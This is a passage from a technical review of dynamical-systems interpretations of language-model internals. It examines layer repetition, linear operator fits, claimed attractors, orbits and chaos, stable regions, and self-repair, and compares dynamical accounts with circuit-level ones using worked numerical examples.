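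Sun and colleagues then replaced a growing number of middle layers with copies of the centre layer. This was the most harmful change they tried, and performance soon fell to the level of random guessing. Skipping the same layers did much less damage. They found that the copies pushed the states away from those the later layers normally receive. The DINOv2 swaps lack this comparison, and its result counts against the idea that the middle layers all compute nearly the same function, because in that case the copies should have changed little.

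The middle layers of Llama2 are therefore not interchangeable copies, but a different repeated map might still approximate them. Suppose each of ten layers adds two vectors to the state, a shared one of length 1 and its own of length 3. Suppose also that all these vectors are at right angles to one another and don't depend on the state. We can then calculate how far each change moves the final state.

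| Change to the ten layers | Distance from the original final state |
|---|---|
| Run them in another order | 0 |
| Apply their average ten times | 0 |
| Apply their average three times | 9.6 |
| Apply their average once | 12.4 |
| Skip all ten | 13.8 |
| Apply one of them ten times | 28.5 |

Repeating one layer is worst because it adds that layer's vector ten times and leaves out the other nine. But repeating the average of the ten gives exactly the right final state. A stretch of layers can therefore behave like one repeated map even though no single layer resembles that map.

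The results for Llama2 follow roughly the same order. Running the middle layers in random or reverse order did less harm than skipping them, as did running them side by side on the same input and averaging their outputs. The best variant fed this average back into the same layers three times. An average of fixed layers is itself a fixed map, so this variant was an autonomous system. Sun and colleagues also found that the best number of repetitions grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers averaged, as the example suggests.

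However, the averaged map contains the weights of every layer it replaces, so its success doesn't mean that the layers do the same thing. In the example, the layers' own vectors have nothing in common. Real layers, unlike those in the example, also depend on the output of earlier layers. Reordering them hurt performance most on mathematical and reasoning tasks, and it hurt Pythia-6.9B more than Llama2. A closer test of the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis in language models would be to train a single block to reproduce the middle layers' states, as Raptor does for images.

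Later work repeats layers more gently. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reapplies a range of layers in models with frozen weights, using interpolation to stabilise the path, and reports modest but consistent gains in accuracy. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reapplies the middle four layers in seven families of models, using Runge–Kutta methods, which compute one step of a differential equation by combining several trial updates. It argues that a middle layer redundant enough to delete safely is also safe to reapply.

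These results don't conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, because all the original layers still run and each repetition is small or partly averaged out. In the ten-layer example, one extra application of a single layer moves the final state by only 3.2. A model may tolerate a change of that size even if none of its layers are alike.

Training a model to use the extra passes gives mixed results. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, added loops to trained Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each looped model with the same model trained identically without the loop, and with the best unlooped use of the same computation. Only the smallest looped model beat both. The looped models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did no better than the same models trained without the loop. Shen, Zhao and Li (2026), in *One Model, Two Paths*, found that training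 a model's middle layers for repeated use can make its ordinary single pass worse, although training for both uses together prevents most of the damage.

It is hard to tell from these scores whether the middle layers act as one shared map, because a shared map could produce either result. An extra pass would change little if the map brought the state to rest, but would overshoot if the map kept the state moving. If the layers do share a map, copies of one layer should be able to replace others, but studies of extra passes don't test this.

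### Fitting one linear operator to all layers

Another approach assumes a shared map from the start and estimates it from data. *Dynamic mode decomposition* collects pairs of successive states and finds the matrix A that minimises

Σ |h(l+1) − A·h(l)|²

where the sum runs over all prompts and all layers. The eigenvalues of A then describe growth, decay and rotation. The theory behind this method uses the *Koopman operator*, which acts on functions of the state instead of the state itself. For a map F, it turns a function g into the function g(F(x)). This operator is linear even if F isn't, but it belongs to one particular F. In a network with different layers, as *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) points out, each layer has its own operator, which researchers must estimate separately.

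In seven language models, Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, instead fitted one matrix to all the layers for each of 57 exam subjects. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B, the matrix predicted the next state with an average error of 18 per cent of that state's length. Part of this accuracy comes from the skip connection, which keeps successive states similar. On five subjects, predicting no change gave an error of 24.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the fitted matrix.

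The fit varied greatly with depth. Kayal and Dashti measure it as 1 minus the squared relative error, which was about 0.99 in the middle layers, 0.73 at the last layer and slightly below zero at the first. Predicting no change would also score 0.99 wherever a layer changes the state by a tenth of its length, so the high score in the middle layers may not show a good fit. They also tried a nonlinear version, which had an error of at least 64 per cent. This is far worse than predicting no change, so it reflects the quality of that version more than whether the layers are linear.

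Fitting a separate matrix to each layer and measuring how much the error falls on new prompts would test whether the layers share an operator. Kayal and Dashti don't make this comparison, though they suggest fitting separate operators to blocks of layers as a next step. They also measure only one-step errors, starting each prediction from the true state. Such errors can reveal little about accuracy over a whole path. When Jacobs and colleagues trained the blocks of their surrogate, Raptor, only to predict the next state from the true one, its accuracy on ImageNet was 3.9 per cent once it had to run on its own outputs.

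Even a map that fits the path perfectly can give the wrong stability. In the earlier example of alternating layers, the state settles into alternating between 4/3 and 2/3. The rule "subtract the state from 2" reproduces this path exactly, since it takes each value to the other. But the rule has slope −1, so a perturbation would keep its size forever, while each real layer halves it. The data come from a single undisturbed path, which doesn't show what happens to perturbations.

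Jacobs and colleagues use results from the same method as evidence of weak attraction in DINOv2. They average the states within each type of token, rescale them to length 1 and fit a single rank-10 matrix across all layers. Its eigenvalues lie just inside the unit circle, close to 1. But keeping the states at constant length makes eigenvalues above 1 in magnitude unlikely, and slow change from layer to layer is enough to put them close to 1. Fitting a single matrix also contradicts the Block-Recurrent Hypothesis, under which the map changes at each block boundary. A fit within one block would be consistent with the hypothesis, but the longest block in DINOv2-Base has only seven transitions per image.

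## Reports of attractors and orbits in trained language models

Researchers have reported attractors, periodic orbits and oscillations in ordinary language models, based on the paths that token vectors take through the layers or across a text. Judging such a report requires knowing what the same measurement would give for a path without the claimed behaviour. A random path gives nearly the same value as some of the published numbers.

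### Moving the state to a new position

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token's vector through the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded it before attention and before the MLP in each layer, which gave 64 states. They also moved the state somewhere else and checked whether it came back, and from this experiment they reported "attractor-like dynamics in the lower layers".

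To choose the new positions, they pooled the states from many texts and all depths and found the two directions in which these states vary most, the first two principal components. They laid a grid over this plane, typically 10 by 10 points, and turned each grid point back into a full vector of 4,096 numbers. During a run on a fixed prompt, they replaced the real state with one of these vectors and plotted its path over the next 12 half-layers. States replaced at layer 0 often ended far from the original path. Those replaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 returned to it more reliably, and those replaced at layer 31 returned least reliably.

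The result at layer 31 is little evidence for or against attraction, because only one or two layers remain in which the state could recover. If every layer halved the difference between the new path and the old one, half of the difference would remain one layer after a replacement, and less than 2 per cent would remain after six. The same contraction would therefore look weaker for a replacement near the end of the stack than for one in the middle. A fair comparison would measure every replacement after the same number of layers.

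The replacement also removes nearly everything that distinguished this prompt, because each grid point specifies only two components and sets all the others to their average over the pooled texts and layers. The new path can return to the old one in the two plotted components while the others still differ. Comparing the full vectors, or just the next-token predictions, would show whether the model had recovered more than those two components.

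Even a full recovery could have come from the other tokens. If the experiment replaced only the last token's vector, attention would keep bringing in the same information from the unchanged earlier tokens, and this shared input could draw the two paths together, as in a driven recurrent network. The result would then show convergence for one token when the earlier tokens are unchanged, but not for the whole residual stream.

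Fernando and Guitchounts also cite the lower mean squared error after replacements in the middle layers. This error depends on where the original path crosses the grid. For example, a coordinate might have ten grid points, at −9, −7 and so on up to 9, and layers that don't change it. The mean squared distance from the grid points to the original path is then 33 if the path is at 0, and 69 if it is at 6. Replacements would therefore seem to recover best wherever the path passes near the middle of the grid. Dividing each final distance by its initial distance would remove this effect.

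They acknowledge that such large jumps may not reveal how the model responds to subtler changes, and suggest adding noise or swapping in states from other texts. Jaca and colleagues have since followed small perturbations through the layers of two other models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters. The perturbations grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to that of the original perturbation, as a linear approximation predicts. The growth in the early layers doesn't fit Fernando and Guitchounts's claim that self-correction is most robust in the lower layers, although the models and the sizes of the perturbations differ.

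Fernando and Guitchounts later found that in layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 per cent of the Jacobians' eigenvalues are larger than 1 in magnitude. Eigenvalues are not a reliable guide to a stack of different layers, so this finding is not reliable evidence for better recovery at mid-depth.

### Counting rotations

*Transformer Dynamics* also claims that single coordinates of the residual stream trace "unstable periodic orbits". For each of the 4,096 coordinates, Fernando and Guitchounts plotted its value at each half-layer against its rate of change there, joined the 64 points in order, and added up how far the path turned. The average was 10.74 full turns per coordinate, but about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers.

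Almost any quantity that rises and falls repeatedly will circle in a plot of its rate of change against its value. The path moves right when it is above the horizontal axis, where the rate of change is positive, and left when it is below. Each rise and fall therefore tends to produce a clockwise loop, even if the quantity doesn't return to its starting value. For example, t + 2 sin t makes one full turn per cycle but ends each cycle about 6.3 higher than it began.

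The observed 10.74 turns are almost exactly what a random walk with no orbit would give, if each step is an independent Gaussian number. When the rate of change at each point is taken as half the difference between its two neighbours, the usual numerical choice, the direction of travel turns by an average of 1/(4√2) of a full turn per step, or about 0.18. Sixty-four points have 62 changes of direction, so the expected total is about 11 turns. These turns are clockwise, which the published formula would count as negative, so the reported figure presumably ignores direction.

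Shuffling the layers can't reveal this problem. Joining the same points in reverse order makes the path turn by the same amount in the opposite direction. A random shuffle is equally likely to produce either order, so the average turn is zero for any set of points, including points from a perfect circle. This assumes that each value keeps its original rate of change during the shuffle, as the result near zero suggests. If the rates were recalculated afterwards, the path would tend to turn clockwise even for shuffled values.

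Shuffling also destroys the continuity between layers, but the skip connection can explain that continuity without orbits, because it copies every coordinate to the next state. Fernando and Guitchounts found correlations above 0.8 between a coordinate's values at successive half-layers. They called this unexpected because nothing in the architecture singles out individual coordinates, but the skip connection would copy the coordinates in any set of axes.

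A useful comparison would keep the continuity and remove only the claimed orbit. The simplest is a random walk whose steps match the typical size of the real ones at each half-layer. Another is an untrained copy of Llama, which has the same skip connections and number of layers. Fernando and Guitchounts later recommended such a baseline for studies of correlations between activations. One could also count rotations along randomly chosen directions instead of the model's own coordinates. If these also gave 11 turns, the count would not depend on anything special about the model's coordinates.

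Even if the paths made far more turns than a random walk, this would not establish a periodic orbit. In a periodic orbit, the full state returns to where it was after a fixed number of steps, and then repeats because the same rule acts again. Here, all the coordinates would have to return at the same layer, and even then the next layer would apply a different rule. The plotted paths also often spiral outwards instead of closing. An unstable orbit is also one that nearby states move away from, and counting turns along undisturbed paths cannot test this.

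The curved paths in the principal-component plots need a similar comparison. A single random walk in thousands of dimensions traces a smooth arc when plotted on its first two principal components, which contain about three quarters of its variance. The comparison is less direct for the published plots because they pool many texts, but a smooth curve in two dimensions is still weak evidence that a network's dynamics are simple. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) finds more generally that the movement from layer to layer is not enough to determine the computation, so it also uses the states' locations at selected depths.

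### A zigzag from token to token

Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, reports a "universal oscillatory signature" in the reasoning of Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. He had them solve problems in law, science, code and mathematics step by step. For each generated token he took the state h_t after the last layer, and for each pair of successive movements he calculated the cosine of the angle between them:

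coherence = average of cos(v_t, v_(t+1)), with v_t = h_(t+1) − h_t

Coherence is 1 for a straight path and −1 for a path that reverses at every step. The measured value was about −0.4 in all four subjects and at both sizes. Anderson concludes that the path zigzags, and suggests that attention and the MLPs push the state in opposite directions.

The measurement cannot test this explanation. It compares the last layer's states for consecutive tokens, but attention and the MLPs alternate within the pass that produces each state. Testing the explanation would require measuring the angle between each attention update and the MLP update that follows it.

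Coherence can also be negative without any oscillation. If vectors a, b and c have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the movements from a to b and from b to c each have length √2 and their inner product is −1, so the cosine between them is −0.5. It is negative because the first movement adds b and the second subtracts it. Unrelated states in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles after their average is subtracted, so they give about the same value.

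If each state keeps a fraction r of the previous state's deviation from the average and adds new random noise, the coherence of the sequence is −(1 − r)/2.

| Sequence of states | Coherence |
|---|---|
| Straight line at constant speed | 1 |
| Random walk | 0 |
| Each state keeps 20% of the last deviation (r = 0.2) | −0.4 |
| Unrelated states | −0.5 |
| Back and forth between two points | −1 |

With r = 0.2, the sequence matches the reported value but doesn't oscillate. The correlation between a state and the ones after it falls from 0.2 to 0.04 to 0.008 without changing sign. A coherence of −0.4 is therefore expected if successive states have little in common. That is plausible in the last layer, where each state is used to predict a different word, and this would also explain why the value is so similar across subjects and model sizes. Evidence of oscillation would have to come from longer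 gaps, for example if states two tokens apart were consistently more alike than neighbouring ones.

### Chaos in generated text

Jaca and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the path across tokens shows signs of chaos. They changed the vectors of a prompt very slightly and had their 1.5-billion-parameter model continue both the original and the altered prompt, generating the most likely token at each step. In about 90 per cent of pairs, the states stayed close, and sometimes moved closer, as long as the two runs produced the same tokens. Once one run produced a different token, the distance between the states jumped.

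In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially on average, but exponential curves generally fitted these distances poorly. Jaca and colleagues argue that the pattern is still consistent with chaos in a system whose outputs are discrete. A simpler possibility is that the two best candidates for the next token had almost the same score, so a tiny difference reversed their order without growing first. The runs would then have continued from different texts, which would make their states differ.

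Their most informative experiment restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. With a window of one token, the two runs never diverged. With very small windows they diverged almost at once, and with large ones after a delay. With medium-sized windows they often never diverged, because the altered prompt left the window before any token had changed. This is good evidence that attention carries the disturbance forward, but it also shows that whether a difference survives can depend on whether its source is still in the window. Sensitivity to initial conditions does not work this way in the Lorenz system, the standard chaotic model they compare their results with.

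That comparison uses recurrence plots, which mark every pair of moments at which the state is similar. Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed share of pairs, such as 3 per cent, always counts as similar. The last layer's plots contain many short diagonal lines, as do plots of the Lorenz system. Such a line appears whenever two stretches of text produce similar sequences of states, and Jaca and colleagues trace some of the regular patterns to lists and repeated phrasing. One could test this by running the model over text written by a person, so that the model doesn't choose the words. If the plots looked the same, they would reflect the structure of language more than the dynamics of generation.

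### Stable regions

Better evidence for something like basins comes from experiments that compare the effects of small and large changes to the state. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded the last token's vector after the first layer of each. Call these vectors A and B. They then ran the rest of the model on the first prompt with mixtures of the two,

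A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1

and measured how far the final state moved from its original value. For prompts with different continuations, the distance hardly changed at first, rose sharply somewhere in the middle and then levelled off again. They call the flat parts stable regions.

In tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the pattern was sharper in larger OLMo and Qwen2 models. It also sharpened during training, and untrained models gave nearly straight lines. The regions seem to be large, because hundreds or thousands of the last layer's MLP gates typically changed sign along a path that crossed only one visible boundary. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other families but not in Gemma. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) later reported flat regions in six models, including Gemma-2-9B,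 using a somewhat different method.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning, because prompts with similar meanings often gave nearly straight lines, as if no boundary lay between them. But in their larger test, the pairs with the least abrupt changes all ended in the same token, and many had little else in common. One pair was "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the". After a single layer, a token's vector still depends heavily on the token itself, so these two vectors for "the" may simply have been close together.

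Whether a stable region is a basin depends on what happens between the first layer and the last, but the experiment treats all the layers after the first as a single function and measures its output. Very different stacks of layers can produce a function with flat parts and a steep boundary. In the earlier example, each of the four layers applies tanh(2x) and pushes positive and negative numbers closer to two separate values. A stack in which the last layer applies a steep step and the others leave the state unchanged would give a similar curve, but it wouldn't bring states closer together over several layers.

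The available evidence suggests that the flattening builds up over several layers rather than in a single step near the end. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues found a smoother curve when they mixed the vectors after layer 7 instead of layer 1, though it still had a clear jump. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also report that the flat regions are more pronounced when more layers lie between the change and the measurement.

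A flat curve still doesn't prove that the layers shrink perturbations, as attraction would require. Suppose a perturbation of size 1 grows to size 3, one of size 2 to size 6, and one of size 3 to size 100. On a plot that runs up to 100, the curve looks flat between the first two points, even though both perturbations have tripled. Janiak and colleagues divide each output distance by the distance at α = 1, which hides any such growth.

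The small perturbations that Jaca et al. followed grew in the early layers, and the exact Jacobians of Llama show strong amplification in a few directions. A stable region could therefore be a set of states that lead to similar outputs even though some differences between them grow through the layers. It would then resemble a coherent set more than a basin, and its final region would consist of states that give the same next-token prediction. This description doesn't require a resting state or any layers beyond the last.

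### Which differences the layers suppress

An error-correcting mechanism should suppress random disturbances more than useful differences, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this selectivity. They start from the idea that language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions must then overlap slightly, so each computation picks up interference from the others. According to the theory they test, a network that computes this way has to remove the interference while preserving the features.

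After an early layer, they turned the last token's vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, then measured how far this moved the state at the second-to-last layer. Because they measured this distance directly, a perturbation could not seem to shrink just because the vectors grew. Some directions came from pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For comparison, they also used random directions and averages of differences between unrelated texts.

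The main question was how two directions combine. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts of each direction in a perturbation, in units of the amount needed to leave the flat region along that direction alone. They fitted the boundary of the flat region with

s₁^p + s₂^p = 1

If p = 2, the boundary is an ellipse, and the two directions are no more special than any mixture of them. If p is larger than 2, a perturbation that mixes them has to be larger than one along either direction alone to have the same effect. A Jacobian alone always gives p = 2, because it turns a sphere of perturbations into an ellipsoid. A larger p is therefore evidence of something that the Jacobian and the finite-time Lyapunov exponents do not measure.

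Across the six models, p averaged about 2.3 for the directions taken from sentence pairs, compared with about 2 for random directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested a toy network whose true features they knew. They found that p was above 2 along those features and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from them. The effect in language models is modest, however. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5 per cent larger than either direction alone to leave the flat region.

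Of these results, this one comes closest to showing attraction in some directions but not others. It shows that the later layers respond selectively, in a way that a linear approximation cannot fully describe. Showing correction would also require evidence that random perturbations lose more of their original size than perturbations that correspond to features.

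## What dynamical descriptions explain that circuits do not

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that later layers suppress some perturbations more than others, but their experiment doesn't identify the heads or neurons responsible. If someone found them, a description in terms of basins or contraction would then need to explain something that the list of parts does not.

### What each account has to deliver

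A researcher giving a circuit account of a behaviour names the parts that produce it, states what each part passes on, and predicts the effect of altering one. A researcher giving a dynamical account chooses a few quantities that describe the state as a whole, specifies how they change from step to step, and predicts where many different inputs or disturbances will lead. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts define understanding roughly as the ability to predict how a change to the input or the model would affect the output in a wide range of cases. Either kind of account could meet this standard.

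Prediction alone is too weak a test, because you can predict a model's output perfectly by running the model. A useful account has to predict the output from much less information than the weights contain. To add to our understanding, a dynamical account also has to improve on the best available circuit.

### Induction heads

Circuits explain how language models continue repeated patterns, with little need for dynamics. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Kovac" and later "Anna" again, and each name is one token. A head in an early layer copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's vector, so the vector for "Kovac" records that "Anna" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query from the second "Anna" that matches the key computed from this record. The head attends to "Kovac" and copies it forward, which raises its score as the next token.

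If this account is right, removing the early head should stop the induction head from finding the match, even though the induction head's own weights are intact. Moving the induction head's layer in front of the early head's layer should also break the circuit, because the record doesn't exist yet. The circuit should work for invented names too, so it covers a very wide range of inputs.

Here two different operations happen once each, at different tokens, so no rule repeats and no state is a fixed point. Calling the set of states that predict "Kovac" an attractor would only restate the outcome. There is also little sign that the network recovers from damage to this circuit. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that later parts often compensate for a missing head, but they informally observe that previous-token heads and induction heads seem to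 be exceptions.

The circuit can even explain robustness that looks like a basin. Attention weights depend exponentially on how well queries and keys match. Suppose there are 100 tokens and the correct one has a matching score 10 higher than all the others. It receives 99.6 per cent of the attention. If a perturbation reduces the lead to 8, it still receives 97 per cent, but with a lead of 4 it receives only 36 per cent. As the perturbation grows, the head's output would barely change at first and then change steeply. This resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found, although the head computes its output in a single step.

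### A line of near-fixed points

Dynamics explains more in recurrent networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network on three sets of reviews. The activity of individual units looked unintelligible, but two or three directions contained about 90 per cent of the variation in the state. In their main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, they used the slow-point search described earlier and found about 500 near-fixed points along a curve.

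They proposed that the network stores the evidence so far as a position on this curve, and tested the consequences. The curve should line up with the direction that the output layer reads, and it did. Without input, the state should quickly reach a nearby point on the curve and stay there, which it also did. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, while neutral words had little effect. The pushes also lasted, as a linear approximation near a fixed point shows. If k words follow a word with input vector x, that word's contribution to the final state is

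Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_in x)

Here J_in turns the input into a change of state. Each mode a of the network has an eigenvalue λ_a, a vector ℓ_a that determines how much of the change enters the mode, and a direction r_a along which the mode moves the state. If |λ_a| is well below 1, the contribution soon disappears. This was true of nearly all modes, but the slowest had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words, and its direction ran along the curve. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so about 84 per cent of the first word's contribution to this mode remains at the end. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 words, so about 17 per cent of the first word's contribution to each remains.

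This account explains why a long stretch of neutral words doesn't erase earlier evidence and why word order hardly matters. It also explains why networks with different internal equations behave alike, since nearly all of them developed the same kind of curve. A list of units and connections would differ for every network. The account extends to other tasks. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) reports that with N classes, the line generalises to a simplex of N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle for three classes.

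The dynamical description is still incomplete. The linear approximation at the nearest fixed point predicted the next state to within about 10 per cent, but the errors accumulated over many steps, and the linear version classified reviews much less accurately. The mechanism essentially counts positive and negative words, so it doesn't explain phrases such as "not bad". Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that networks with gates beat a word-counting classifier by a few percentage points, which suggests that they do something more. Their results support this mainly on Yelp reviews, where the best network scored 95.8 per cent and word counting scored 93.4. On IMDB film reviews, word counting beat all four types of network.

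Dynamics can also help explain how a network handles context. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* studies an artificial task in which "extremely" strengthens the sentiment of the next word and "not" reverses the sentiment of the next four. A trained network again had a line of near-fixed points, and each of these two words had its own modes, which decayed at a rate suited to how long the word's effect had to last.

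These results don't transfer directly to the layers of a transformer. A recurrent network has to learn an eigenvalue close to 1, or it would forget early words. A transformer's skip connections already preserve information from one layer to the next, so it doesn't need to learn a line of fixed points to do this. It also doesn't need to accumulate evidence word by word, because a single attention head can average the sentiment of all the words in one layer. The same task would therefore have a short explanation in terms of circuits.

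### Recovery after damage

Recovery from damage is the transformer behaviour most promising as a candidate for a dynamical explanation, because it resembles a return to an attracting path. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts and tracked the score of the most likely next token. When they damaged middle layers, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout or any other method that disables parts at random, so such methods can't explain the recovery.

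Very different states can give one token the same score, so the scores alone don't show that the state returned to its original path. The changes in later layers also suggest a more local explanation. In one example, after attention layer 18 was removed, attention layer 20 contributed more, while other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score lowered it less.

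Rushing and Nanda traced such compensation, which they call self-repair, to smaller parts. They define a head's direct effect as the amount that its own output adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is missing and the score falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Some of it comes from the normalisation before the output, which divides the final state by a factor S proportional to its length. If removing the head changes this factor to S′, and no other part responds, then

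change in score = (S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15 and the state is 2 per cent shorter without the head, so that S/S′ is about 1.02. The score then falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. As in the earlier example of growing length, this rescaling can look like correction, although no later head or neuron has reacted. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

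Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In dynamical terms, the neuron's response opposes the perturbation and leaves 30 per cent of it, which is contraction along one direction. The circuit and dynamical accounts describe the same event and differ only on how general it is.

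Backup heads provide the most detailed circuit-level explanation of how later heads make up for removed ones. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "After Tom and Lucy left, Tom gave a key to". Three heads known as Name Movers copy the right name, "Lucy", to the output. The study removes all three and measures how each later head's contribution changes, then calculates that head's share of the total repair. It attributes the repair to particular heads whose attention depends on what the Name Movers write. Backup heads, for example, normally attend less to the name because the Name Movers have already written it.

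The two accounts lead to different predictions. If the layers generally pull states back towards their original path, removing any small set of parts should not prevent recovery, and the model should also recover from random perturbations that no head would produce. If backup parts are responsible, researchers should be able to identify them on one set of prompts and prevent recovery on similar new prompts by removing them too.

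The evidence is mixed, but it fits a patchwork of local mechanisms better than one restoring pull shared by all layers. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined, so a short fixed list of backup neurons would not explain the repair. But a general pull should also repair the loss of induction heads, yet that loss apparently goes unrepaired. For the same head, the repair also varies widely from token to token and sometimes exceeds the original loss.

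Rushing and Nanda also discuss the *iterative inference hypothesis*, which is close to a dynamical account. On this view, the current state is a provisional answer, and many layers each reduce its error. If one head fails to make a correction, the error stays in the state, and a later head with the same ability can correct it. They found tentative support by adding a head's own output to its input. Some heads then wrote less, as if the correction had already been made. Other heads wrote more, which would push the state further in the same direction.

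### Recovery from corrupted text

Removing a head, as in these experiments, can create internal states that no text would produce. Damaging the input instead avoids this problem. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLPs to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then replaced some of the numbers. The models often still gave the right continuation, even though they had trained only on correct sequences.

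To find where the corruption mattered, Garg and Beck ran the model on the corrupted sequence and replaced its states at individual tokens with those from the clean run. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, a replacement at a corrupted token changed the score of the right answer about 20 times as much as one at an intact token. By the fourth or fifth layer, intact tokens mattered more, and in the late layers almost all of the effect came from the token where the model makes its prediction. Five pretrained language models showed a similar shift. Attention has to carry this influence from token to token, so a circuit study could start with the attention heads in the layers where the shift happens.

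Garg and Beck argue that recovery doesn't depend on any particular group of heads within a layer, because accuracy hardly fell when they removed four, six or all eight heads of one layer. But they averaged accuracy over the layers they tested, and in a ten-layer model a single indispensable layer would lower that average by only about a tenth. Removing heads from only one layer at a time also can't reveal a backup in another layer.

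Garg and Beck offer a more dynamical explanation of why recovery sometimes fails. They moved the clean state step by step towards the corrupted one and compared the change in the answer's score with a linear prediction. The prediction was always worse for sequences on which the model failed. A quarter of the way along, its error was about twice as large for these sequences as for the successful ones, and by the end it was about four times as large. They argue that a larger displacement alone would have kept the ratio between the two errors constant, and conclude that the failures pass through regions where the response is more curved.

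The growing ratio doesn't support that conclusion. If the error is purely quadratic, it grows with the square of the step size in both groups, so the ratio stays constant. If the error also has higher-order terms, the ratio can grow just because the failures are displaced further. Suppose the error is x² + x⁴ for every sequence, where x is the distance from the clean state, and successes end at a distance of 2 and failures at 2.83. The ratio then rises from 2.4 a quarter of the way along to 3.6 at the end, although both groups follow the same curve. Comparing failures and successes at equal distances from the clean state would show whether failures meet more curvature.

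### Removed layers, lost dimensions and sharp boundaries

Sun and colleagues found that language models tolerate the loss of a middle layer. A simple dynamical explanation is that every middle layer makes a small step along a similar course, so removing one only shortens the path a little. The circuit-level alternative is that the missing layer contained nothing essential for that prompt, or that a later layer compensated for its absence. Removing two layers could distinguish these explanations. If the layers make small steps along a shared course, removing both should do roughly as much damage as the two separate removals added together. If one layer can compensate for the other, removing either should do almost no damage, but removing both should do a lot. The circuit account also predicts that removing a layer with an important induction head harms predictions on repeated text far more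 than on other text, which there is no reason to expect if the layers make interchangeable small steps.

The loss of dimensions across depth is harder to describe with circuits, because it comes from how the layers combine. The Jacobian of Llama's last layer alone has an effective rank of about 436, compared with about 7 for the whole stack, so studying one layer at a time would not reveal the loss. The best alternative explanation at the circuit level is that a few heads or neurons in the early layers, where the effective rank falls most steeply, amplify a few directions far more than the rest. One could test this by removing those parts' contributions, recalculating the Jacobians, and checking whether the effective rank recovers. If the loss is a collective effect, removing any small set of parts should make little difference.

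In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts begin to connect the dynamics to the network's structure. They group coordinates of the residual stream whose values vary together across texts, then test whether coordinates linked to several groups amplify perturbations more. In OLMo, this was true in 24 of 32 layers after training and in none before. The median difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and in Gemma more layers showed the opposite pattern than showed this one. Many heads and neurons also write to each coordinate, so the result doesn't show which of them cause the amplification.

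Sensitivity near decision boundaries could have a circuit explanation, as in the attention example, where a head abruptly stops attending to the right token. It could also have a dynamical explanation, in which several layers each stretch the difference between two classes a little. To compare them, one could move a state across a boundary while holding one head's attention weights at their original values. If the sharp change disappears, that head is responsible. If small differences still grow over many layers whichever head is held fixed, the dynamical explanation is better. Measuring exponents alone can't settle this, because the pattern of exponents in hidden layers is partly independent of the classifier's decisions, as Panahi and colleagues showed.

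### Do dynamical models explain or only describe?

Philosophers of neuroscience disagree about whether a dynamical model can explain a system without identifying its parts. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that it cannot, because a model explains a phenomenon only if elements of the model plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. Without this mapping, they argue, the model only redescribes what happens. A falling barometer, for instance, predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because the barometer plays no part in causing the storm.

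The same distinction applies to transformers. Garg and Beck trained a linear classifier on a language model's state after the first block to predict whether the model would fail on a corrupted prompt. On average, it gave a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen success 78 per cent of the time. The classifier could help a user decide which answers to check, but it doesn't explain the failures, because it might be detecting something that accompanies them without causing them.

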